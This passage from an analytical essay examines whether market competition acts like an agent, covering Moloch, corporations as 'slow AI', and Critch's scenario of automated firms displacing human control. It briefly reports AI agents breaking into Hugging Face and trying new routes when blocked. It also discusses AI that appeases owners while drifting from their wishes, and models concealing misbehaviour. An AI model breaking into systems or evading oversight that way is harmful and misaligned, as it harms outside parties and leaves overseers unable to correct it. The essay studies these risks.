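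| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |

The agents have the same goals in all three equilibria, and only their expectations of each other differ. The middle equilibrium is unstable, since a small change in expectations moves the economy away from it. There are three equilibria only if the risk responds very strongly to diversion. With the other numbers unchanged, Pinter's condition guarantees a single equilibrium if the probability that diverting all capacity would cause a disaster is 94% or less.

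Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values and found that their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. This is a weak test, as Pinter recognizes, because the estimates are not measurements. The price channel also works only on agents that put some weight on profit, so it would not restrain an agent that put weight only on its score.

### What decides the direction

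Competition improves the behaviour of AI systems when the people who choose between them can see a fault and suffer from it themselves. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files will quickly lose those users. A sales agent that invents features may succeed for longer, depending on how easily buyers can return the product. A system that writes false but entertaining posts may never lose readers, because they may not find out that the posts are false. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish a job faster could appeal to its owner even if the owner knows about the break-in, because the damage falls on someone else.

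More competition should therefore make the first kind of fault rarer, but it may make the last kind more common. Liability can change this by making the owner pay for damage, and outside testing can reveal faults that buyers would miss. Both work only while people decide which systems to run. If AI systems controlled their own copying, customers could no longer limit a system's spread by refusing to buy it.

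## Capitalism and corporations as slow AI

Some writers think that companies and markets are already artificial intelligences with harmful goals. They disagree about what follows. It could mean that AI is as dangerous as people fear, that the fear is really about capitalism, or that AI needs the kind of regulation that companies need.

### From Marx to the shoggoth

The idea that competition controls its participants is much older than computers. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that competition acts on each capitalist as an external coercive law, because he must keep expanding his capital to preserve it. Capital doesn't need a mind for this argument to hold. One of Marx's examples is an 1863 petition from 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood. The owners deplored the working conditions of the children they employed, but wrote that no agreement among manufacturers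 could end them, and asked for a law. Parliament passed one the next year. The owners wanted much the same thing as the AI developers' employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

In the early 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from human resources. He thought that people could not steer this process and should not try. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi list Land's vision among the myths that debates about AI inherited from the 1990s. The vision is hard to treat as anything but a myth, since no observation could count against an intelligence that acts from the future.

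The writer Tim Maly made a more modest suggestion in *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013). He had read about an imaginary AI whose makers press a button whenever it gets an answer right. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed continuously. Maly wondered whether the pursuit of profit had gone the same way. On this view, companies long made money mainly by improving their customers' lives, so profit stayed close to human welfare without being the same thing. Then they became powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. Maly called these thoughts hasty and attached "about a million caveats".

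Stross popularized the phrase "slow AI" in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017. He dated the invention of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain let anyone register a company for a fee. A company is a legal person with goals, and it can replace any of its workers, including its chief executive. Stross compared companies to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. A company may exist to make electric cars or beer, but it also has to make money to avoid going bust or being bought by a larger company.

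Shalizi had described something similar in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). People who expect a "Singularity" think machine intelligence will soon transform human life beyond recognition. Shalizi replied that the industrial revolution had already done so, by creating markets and bureaucracies that constantly calculate and expand. He called their tendency to expand a "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human.

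In June 2023 Farrell and Shalizi developed the idea in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*. In a novel by H. P. Lovecraft, shoggoths are shapeless servants that rebel against their makers, and people online had begun to use them to represent large language models. Farrell and Shalizi argued that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies were shoggoths too. Farrell (2023) explains in *Shoggoths amongst us* that a company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what it costs. The price summarizes knowledge that no single person has. Officials summarize a population with statistics and categories, and a language model summarizes an enormous amount of writing.

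Each summary leaves out details, and someone may profit from the omission. Farrell and Shalizi cite nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades. The owners of grain elevators could mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it at the higher grade's price. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organize against a system that looked purely technical.

Farrell's conclusion is almost the opposite of Land's. He thinks that markets, bureaucracies and language models all lack intelligence and can't make choices, although they have tendencies that nobody in particular wants. In his view, calling the market a giant reasoning machine is therefore the same mistake as calling a language model intelligent. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026) connects this to the Marxist idea that people mistake relations among themselves for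 an independent thing that controls them. By that standard, Land made this mistake too.

### One company or a whole economy

These writers don't all mean the same thing by slow AI. A company has a board, a budget and usually a plan, so one can ask what it is trying to do and who decided it, but an economy has none of these. The economist Brad DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) applies the term "slow-AIs" to whole markets and bureaucracies. Maly begins with firms that seek profit and ends with capitalism as a single AI that realizes it can remake the planet.

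Stross makes the same move openly. He says the car industry is a paperclip maximizer only when combined with the oil companies, road builders and accident insurers. Together they form an "ecosystem" that kills about 1.25 million people on the roads each year as a side effect of selling cars.

But these industries have different interests. In 1981 the US government cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers, who pay for accidents, sued to restore the rule, while carmakers defended the cancellation. The insurers won in the Supreme Court in 1983. Describing both sides as parts of one maximizer leaves out this conflict, which helped make cars safer.

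The distinction also affects whether the word "optimizer" applies. Under the search-based definition, a company with planners may qualify, but an economy does not, even if it reliably moves towards a bad outcome, as the fish farms do. Evidence that Facebook pursues advertising revenue is therefore not evidence that capitalism has a goal.

### Chiang's essay and Alexander's reply

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes the best-known attempt to use the analogy to argue against fear of AI. He begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is designed to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists take such stories seriously because they know companies that behave this way, growing as fast as they can and ruining competitors without regard for the consequences.

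Chiang used to find it odd that these imaginary machines could solve problems beyond any human but lacked what he calls "insight", the ability most adults have to step back and ask whether they are doing the right thing. Then he noticed that corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He accepts that the fears are probably sincere, but thinks Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He was more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

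Alexander replied a few weeks later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agrees that corporations and future AIs are alike, since both are non-human optimizers, but denies that this makes AI less of a threat. A fusion power plant would work much like a star, but that doesn't make fusion plants impossible.

Alexander also distrusts explanations based on projection, because people can invent them for anything. One could say, for example, that physicists believe in black holes because star scientists like Einstein suck up all the money in a university. Chiang's story also gets the history wrong, since Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky developed the argument about AI before the technology industry took an interest in it. Alexander compares Chiang's reasoning to dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities warn about it and Hollywood has its own scandals.

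Alexander is right that the motives of people who hold a belief don't show whether it is true. But his readers fairly complained that he gives hardly any reason to think AI is dangerous and doesn't address Chiang's criticism of capitalism, which some of them took to be the main point of Chiang's essay.

He does remark that Facebook "knows" people enjoy seeing their friends in person, since its employees know it, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI could likewise understand what people value without caring about it. Chiang describes corporations in nearly the same way, as organizations whose leaders have insight and don't use it. Chiang's own example therefore undermines his expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would decide against the strawberry fields.

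Farrell also thinks that understanding markets and bureaucracies should stop people worrying about a Singularity, but his argument makes no claims about anyone's hidden motives. It depends on whether AI systems, like markets, have no aims of their own. This was easier to believe of a chatbot in 2023 than of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether or not they had intentions, those agents took a long series of steps towards a result, and when they met an obstacle in one place, they tried another.

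A reader of Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* also objected that markets and governments would disappear if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear could carry on without us. Shalizi himself notes in *On Shoggothim* (2023) that the older systems "actually run on human beings".

### Comparing the features

Yudkowsky tested the analogy in detail in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the website Arbital. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, discusses some of the same points in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* Both consider single companies, so the table adds a column for economies.

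| Feature | A company | A market economy | The AI that Yudkowsky fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Each decision takes as long as people need to make it | Traders' software reacts in microseconds, but factories take years to build | Acts faster than people can respond |
| Copying | Can copy its documents and software, but not its best staff | Firms imitate each other imperfectly | Runs exact copies of itself that cooperate |
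| Goals | Profit, mixed with what its managers want for themselves | None for the whole | One goal, which all its parts serve |
| Human parts | Staff, who can refuse or resign | Workers, customers and owners | None |
| Outthinking people | Better at work that many people can share, rarely at strategy | Prices often reflect more than any one person knows | Better at nearly everything |
| Law | Courts can punish the company and its directors | Legislatures can change the incentives, but there is nobody to prosecute | May act before any court can |

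Miles distinguishes two kinds of speed, how much work a system completes in a given time and how long it takes to respond. Posting a disk full of data moves more information per day than an old dial-up connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Similarly, a company with thousands of employees can finish a design that would take one engineer several lifetimes, but it can't react faster than the people in it. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies.

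When software takes over trading, prices can move too fast for any official to intervene. On 6 May 2010, for example, automated trading helped push US share prices down by several per cent in minutes, and they recovered most of the loss within the hour. Exchanges now pause trading automatically when a share price moves too fast, so the law can sometimes respond fast enough if people write the response in advance.

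In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes minds that are faster than ours, groups that achieve more together, and minds that think better. Corporations come closest to the second kind, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* Yudkowsky's example is Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than hire a strong player. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

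Miles uses a simple model to explain why numbers help so little. Suppose people's ideas for solving a problem have an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two-thirds of them score between 80 and 120. If a company collects one idea from each employee and always chooses the best, ten employees will reach about 131 on average, a hundred will reach 150 and a thousand will reach 165. Seven billion would reach only about 228. (Miles reports lower scores from his simulation, such as 135 for a thousand people. They fit a standard deviation about half as large as the one he states, but they level off in the same way.)

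A real company would do worse, because its employees tend to have similar ideas and its managers may not recognize the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. A committee of human experts would probably have rejected it. The LessWrong post *The UFAI among us* points out that information also gets lost inside companies, which pass it down the hierarchy better than up.

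Investors can recognize mistakes that a company's managers miss. Yudkowsky notes that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid. But the market has no plan and can't make the company change course, and the managers who do make the company's plans lack some of what investors know.

Yudkowsky thinks companies don't pursue profit by every possible means partly because their managers face personal risks. If a company would gain from murdering a rival's chief executive, the shareholders would get most of the benefit, while the managers who arranged it would risk prison. Another reason, in his view, is that companies consist of people. Even the people in a tobacco company, who sold a deadly product for decades, would object to being turned into paperclips themselves.

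This is less reassuring about harm to outsiders. One of DeLong's examples of what impersonal systems can do is the Holocaust, whose bureaucracy was also staffed by people. Human staff can stop an organization from doing something only if enough of them refuse to do it.

Companies may also lose these limits. Miles assumes for simplicity that they don't use AI, but Stross had already said in 2017 that they keep each worker only as long as no software can do the job more efficiently. Each replacement can make a company faster, easier to copy and less likely to have its instructions refused. Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* describes the extreme case, a fully automated economy. A company in that economy would literally be an AI system, and it would no longer be slow.

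### What the record of companies can tell us

The analogy does support one part of the case for worrying about AI, which is that a system can pursue a measurable target at people's expense even when most of the people in it mean well. DeLong cites the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. This gave officers a reason to inflate the count, sometimes by including civilians. The problem of badly chosen goals therefore already exists outside science fiction.

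The comparison with corporations doesn't imply that AI will cause a catastrophe. Companies have existed for centuries, during which people have become much richer. The AI researcher Katja Grace cites this record as a reason to doubt the basic argument for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that governments are the better comparison because the largest ones are much more powerful than any company. Governments also have a worse record than companies. In Maoist China, as Farrell and Shalizi recount, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain that the provinces couldn't spare, and more than 30 million people starved.

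But all of these organizations depended on people and moved at human speed, so neither record is much evidence about a system without those limits. Yudkowsky makes this point against the claim that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a corporation. It applies equally to anyone who argues from corporate misdeeds that superintelligence would be deadly, since that conclusion needs evidence about AI systems themselves.

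The inference about regulation is stronger, because the differences between companies and AI support it. Stross describes two ways regulators fail. The industry they oversee can capture them, as Crowe had also described, or they can act too late. European rules on website cookies took effect in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people, and Uber had operated for about eight years before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. If laws lag behind companies, they will probably lag further behind software that changes faster. Stross also credits regulators with seat belts and crumple zones, so he isn't arguing that regulation is useless.

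In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders try to sort out which problems call for which remedy. They treat an AI that mixes up facts or falls for simple tricks as a technical problem. They treat who benefits from AI, and who pays for its electricity, as questions of incentives. They quote Chiang's 2021 remark that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism". The word "most" makes this claim easier to defend than his 2017 essay.

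Schneier and Sanders's main example is an AI assistant for doctors. The same software could give each doctor more time to listen to patients, or let managers give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. (A public hospital with a tight budget might also make the second choice, so the incentive need not come from capitalism.) Flattery is a mixed case. Schneier and Sanders call it a technical problem, but one that developers have neglected because users like it.

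One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether a problem would remain if a public body without a profit motive built the system. Schneier and Sanders mention one such system, the Swiss model Apertus, which public institutions trained on licensed data using hydropower. Such a developer would have less reason to make its model flatter people or to hide how much energy it uses. But public ownership would not fix a model that had learned in training to conceal misbehaviour. It also would not stop criminals from using a capable model that anyone could download, as one of Schneier's readers objected.

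Schneier and Sanders want stronger antitrust enforcement, and they want companies to pay for the environmental damage they do, pay higher taxes on profits and have a legal duty to people other than shareholders. They oppose slowing AI down because they think proposals for a pause treat a social problem as a technical one. Their distinction between social and technical problems does not support that conclusion. A developer that moves faster than it thinks safe because rivals might overtake it is responding to an incentive. A speed limit on all developers would change that incentive, much as the law of 1864 changed the potters' incentives.

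## What describing the process as an agent adds and hides

Claim (d) is that competition pursues its direction as an agent would. One way to test this is to see how much we can explain without an agent. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that continue regardless of who performs each step. Its first example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. People change places, and whoever is in front tends to choose the route. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

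Critch thinks some risks from AI are similar. Fixing or shutting down one company's system may achieve little, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

### The production web

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another because they can make deals faster than people can. Soon they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies are doing harm, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and humanity dies.

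Critch then changes the details but keeps the ending.

| Version | What AI takes over first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies stop using banks, and regulators lose track of them |
| 1b | Engineering | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate too, and countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind |
| 1d | Deal-making, by organizations that consist only of software | Free houses and favourable news keep the public happy, so governments react too slowly |

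All four versions involve competitive pressure to produce, which Critch calls a control loop. A company that slows down loses business until it speeds up or disappears, so the economy keeps automating, and one can predict this trend without knowing which jobs will go first. Critch writes that the pressure doesn't "care" how the web develops, putting the word in quotation marks himself. He declines to call such processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. He does sketch a definition for readers who want to call them agents anyway, in which an agent runs on other agents if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them.

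Four stories by one author with the same ending don't show that the ending is hard to avoid. The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, which is why the straggler catches up, but nobody in the production web wants humanity to die. Only the companies' incentives keep that process going, so its robustness depends on how strong those incentives are. One reader objected that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change, when large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and customers may object. The slow decline of weak manufacturing plants supports this objection.

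### Would aligned companies still serve their owners?

Paul Christiano made a more basic objection in the comments. Suppose each company's AI is aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it tries to do what they want. Competition would give the company a reason to produce and reinvest a lot, but the shareholders would still decide what to do with the proceeds. An aligned AI chief executive would warn the board about where competition was leading. If oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to keep the shareholders alive as to keep the factories running.

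Christiano also thought that caring about people would be only a small handicap. By his estimate, if investors on average save 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, your share falls by only about a third, which helps his case.)

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. But the meetings slow the company down, and the directors eventually tell it to act without them, even if it warns that it will then serve them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared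 about and nobody corrected the losses, about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions and almost nothing after 100,000.

Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy while drifting away from what they really want is a clear example of misalignment. So the two disagree partly about what "misalignment" means. They may also disagree about how much work it takes to check an AI system, as another commenter suggested. If a few people can do it in a couple of days, better rules and less competitive pressure might be enough to keep the checks going. But if each check takes much of the effort that went into training the system, it would be better to fix the system itself.

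Critch also suggested that the parts of different societies devoted to production would cooperate so well that they would overwhelm those societies. Christiano asked why American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese ones, since firms that gave away what they knew would lose to firms that charged for it. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but such a deal is much weaker than an alliance against their owners. Competition fierce enough to make companies ruthless should also make them ruthless towards each other.

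Carl Shulman, another participant, thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for about 40% of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. He also thought honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders if the race was about to kill them. Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century.

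Christiano's objection seems right about companies whose AI systems are aligned, but Critch's reply gives a plausible reason why competing companies might not have such systems. AI developers that shorten safety tests to meet a launch date are already doing something like cancelling the meetings with the board. The two views suggest different remedies, neither of which requires thinking of competition as an agent. One is to build AI systems that care about human survival, and the other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. The two can work together, as Critch says himself.

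### The intentional stance

It might still be useful to talk as if competition were an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. With a chess computer, one could calculate what its circuits will do (the physical stance), work from how its program is meant to function (the design stance), or assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is often the only practical one against a strong program.

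Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour we can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), explains that anything counts as such a system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it will act rationally, whether or not it "really" has beliefs.

Even a simple device can be described as an agent. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a thermostat set to 65 degrees. One can say that it closed the switch because it noticed the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted the room to be warmer and thought that closing the switch would help. But a strip of metal that bends as it cools explains every such case equally well. An animal looking for food is different, because it uses many methods in response to many kinds of sensation. Its goal connects all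 this behaviour, which would look like unrelated movements in a purely physical account.

Companies may respond to the same competitive pressure by cutting prices, dismissing workers, buying robots or lobbying a minister. A list of the physical events would miss what these responses have in common, which is that each company expects to make money. This makes competition look like an animal pursuing a goal, but it is the companies that have the goal.

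### Evolved agents and evolution as an agent

Biologists face a similar question. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways they use the language of agents. They may treat an evolved organism as an agent, for example by saying that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, or they may treat evolution itself as an agent, as if natural selection wanted better cacti. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks the first is justified and the second often leads to confusion.

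Writers can easily slip from describing a participant in a process as an agent to describing the process itself as one. Biologists talk about "selfish genes" that try to spread, but *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* suggests that this language more accurately describes the evolutionary process acting on genes. Similarly, someone may begin by saying that a company wants profit and end by saying that competition wants it. Alexander's Moloch represents the process as an agent, although he said that the system isn't one.

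Okasha thinks it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved to serve a single overall goal. Some flowering plants contain mitochondrial genes that make the plants sterile as males. This helps the genes, which pass to the next generation through seeds and not pollen, but it doesn't help the plant, so we can't describe the sterility as one of the plant's goals. An economy has many conflicts like this, such as the one between carmakers and insurers over airbags.

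Wilson objects that people are agents even though they too have conflicting motives, so unity of purpose is a matter of degree. If he is right, the conflicts within an economy are not enough to refute claim (d).

Some biologists doubt that agency explains much even about organisms. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reject the idea that organisms have a form of agency that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. Gardner (2019) takes a more practical view, stated in the title *The agent concept is a scientific tool*. If the concept is a tool, we can ask whether it helps us see anything about competition that we would otherwise miss.

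### Blocking a path

If somebody blocks the usual route to an outcome, an agent that wants it will look for another route, and may accept a loss now to get the outcome later. If competition shows the same pattern, we still have to check whether the companies' own plans already explain it.

The evolution of bacteria shows how much a process can do without planning. After doctors began to use penicillin, strains spread that could break it down. Some strains resist other drugs by pumping them out of the cell, and others by changing the part of the cell that the drug attacks. Evolution can look as if it is searching for a way around each drug.

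Doctors can exploit natural selection's lack of foresight. Suppose one bacterium in 10 million can survive one drug, one in 10 million can survive another, and the two traits are unrelated. In an infection of a billion bacteria, about a hundred can survive each drug. If doctors give one drug at a time, the survivors of the first can multiply and later produce descendants that also resist the second. If doctors give both at once, only one bacterium in 100 trillion can survive, so probably none of the billion will. An agent could prepare both defences in advance, but natural selection doesn't favour a defence before it is useful.

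Companies, unlike bacteria, can plan. A ban on cigarette advertising on American television and radio took effect in January 1971, and the industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell by about 30% that year. The companies probably didn't mind much, because a lot of their advertising only took smokers from each other. But they put more money into magazines, billboards and other promotion, and by 1975 their inflation-adjusted spending was roughly back to its old level.

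This is about the best evidence for claim (d). High spending returned through magazines and billboards, although the companies would have been better off if they had all spent less. But each company wanted more customers, and its marketing staff looked for new ways to reach them, which explains the return. This explanation also implies that a company would have cut its advertising if the advertising had stopped being profitable, even if that left the industry's total spending low.

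Showing that competition itself has a goal would require a case in which the old outcome returns after every competitor has lost its own reason to bring it about. In the lake example, a charge that makes filters profitable ends the pollution, and nothing in the model brings it back. Real examples are also hard to think of. A trade association may work around a new law on behalf of a whole industry, but in that case the agent is the association rather than competition.

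Bourrat and Barron (2026) argue in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that talk of goals can still be useful for things that have none. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood is much shorter than explaining the muscles, nerves and fluid dynamics involved, and asking what an organ is for can suggest experiments. A regulator could likewise have asked how a clever opponent would keep cigarette advertising going. This would probably have led the regulator to magazines and billboards quickly, because the companies' marketing staff were asking much the same question.

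Bourrat and Barron also warn that such descriptions can fail outside the conditions they were made for, and that people may start to take them literally. For example, biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her. The regulator's imaginary opponent could mislead in the same way. If the regulator imagines an opponent who wants advertising for its own sake and would never give up, it might not think of making advertising unprofitable.

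### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Blaming Moloch can hide the responsibility of the people involved. Critch quotes an example by the AI researcher Katja Grace in which Bob's AI makes his business a great success at the expense of the future. The outcome required both Bob's willingness and an AI with the wrong values, so Grace concludes that "they chose it together", which makes it no less Bob's choice.

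AI developers sometimes argue that if they hold back, a less careful rival will go ahead. Even if this is true, it only partly excuses them. Suppose that releasing a system would cause 1,000 deaths, and that there is a 90% chance a rival would otherwise release an equally dangerous one. Holding back would still prevent 100 deaths on average, and it might delay the harm if the rival went ahead. The 90% is the developer's estimate, and a developer that wants to release its system has a reason to guess high. If five developers all reason this way, each can cite the other four as rivals that would go ahead without it.

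Holding back could also do harm, for example if the careful developer would have used its lead to make everyone safer. But that is a claim about how the developer will use its lead, which outsiders can check.

Personifying competition can also make its results look inevitable. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly built a much larger programme. This was not a disaster for the United States, which had nuclear weapons and little military use for germs, so the side that refuses to compete does not always lose its place. Holding back on AI might be a much greater disadvantage, but one has to estimate the disadvantage to know.

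### When talk of a race feeds the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that hears that its rival is trying to dominate AI has more reason to hurry and less reason to cooperate on safety. They distinguished this danger from two others, that developers in an actual race might neglect safety and that winning could give the winner too much power.

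The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by the end of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, many fewer than the United States. The American build-up continued anyway. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that his country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union built up its own forces in the meantime, so the mistaken belief in a gap helped to start an arms race.

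Experiments suggest that even the name of a game can change how people play it. In 2004 the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported that about two-thirds of players cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma called the Community Game, but only about a third did when the same game was called the Wall Street Game. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect, but it vanished when one player moved after seeing what the other had done. They concluded that the name changes what people expect of each other rather than what they want.

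Governments may behave differently from students playing for small sums, but expectations also matter in the stag hunt. A hunter there needed 75% confidence in the other to hunt stag, so a speech that lowered that confidence from 80% to 70% would change the decision, even if nothing in the speech were true of the other hunter. The same speech would not change the decision in a strict prisoner's dilemma.

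This objection applies more to talk of an "AI race" that one side must win than to Moloch. People who use Alexander's image usually want everyone to stop. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described intense competitive pressure to ask for a way to slow down together, and their public request may have made their rivals less pessimistic. The effect probably depends on whether the speaker then proposes winning or an agreement.

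### Blaming rules instead of people

The best defence of the image is that it directs blame away from individual greed and towards rules. If people think sweatshops exist because their owners are greedy, they may try to shame the owners or replace them with better people, but the new owners would face the same customers and rivals. Alexander's account directs attention to what would let a decent owner pay more without going bankrupt. It can also make reform easier, because owners may support a rule that doesn't treat them as villains, as the Staffordshire potters did when they asked for a law on child labour.

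Marx took a similar view of responsibility. In the preface to *Capital*, he wrote that he was less inclined than anyone to hold individuals responsible for social relations that had made them what they were. He made this point without personifying the process, as does Critch when he says that competition gradually excludes people from control. The advantage therefore comes from looking at incentives, which doesn't require treating the process as an agent.

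A name like Moloch is easier to remember than "robust agent-agnostic process", and it may bring the problem to people who would never read about game theory. But lawmakers can't regulate Moloch itself, so they still have to examine the particular competitive trap and find out whether it needs a tax, an inspection or a limit on entry.

### The gardener

Describing competition as a single enemy suggests that it has a single solution. At the end of his essay, Alexander calls for a "Gardener" over the whole universe who would optimize for human values, and says this is the only way to stop competition from eroding them. He has in mind something like what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order coordinated enough to prevent competitive traps. Earlier in the essay he was less certain, writing that perfect coordination by one authority risks a Stalin, that complete freedom from authority leaves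 everyone in the traps, and that choosing between them is hard.

Carlsmith discusses this change in a 2024 essay and concludes that Alexander is willing to run a substantial risk of a Stalin. He finds the same willingness in Yudkowsky, who thinks someone must use AI to stop everyone else from building a system that kills us all. Yudkowsky's example of the power needed is the ability to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he says he doesn't advocate doing so. Carlsmith points out that anyone with that power could do much else.

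Carlsmith also notices that the danger awkwardly resembles the proposed solution. People fear an AI that wants to rule the universe and use all its resources. But if any sufficiently capable agent would want this, and the solution is to install a ruler with our values, then our only objection is that the wrong agent might win. Many people's suspicion of power isn't only about who holds it, partly because of what twentieth-century dictators did while claiming to do good. Carlsmith thinks traditions such as individual rights and checks and balances contain lessons that are easy to miss if we see the world only as a contest between agents with different goals.

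He accepts some control. He thinks building biological weapons in a basement should be illegal, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, we should accept the consequences. The case for a gardener also depends on facts he says we need to examine, including how much of a disadvantage goodness is and how well very intelligent agents would coordinate without a ruler.

Competition isn't an opponent that can get around every partial measure, so partial measures can work, which makes Alexander's "only way" less convincing. A charge can clean up the lake without anyone governing the rest of the owners' lives, and many countries can enforce a minimum tax without a world government. Some AI risks may need rules that apply everywhere, because a single uncontrolled developer could do irreversible harm, but such rules don't require one ruler who decides everything. Governments could agree on a few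 limits and share the job of enforcing them, with courts and inspectors who can challenge one another. Making the agreement strong enough to stop the most dangerous projects would be difficult, but governments could still correct it if they got it wrong.
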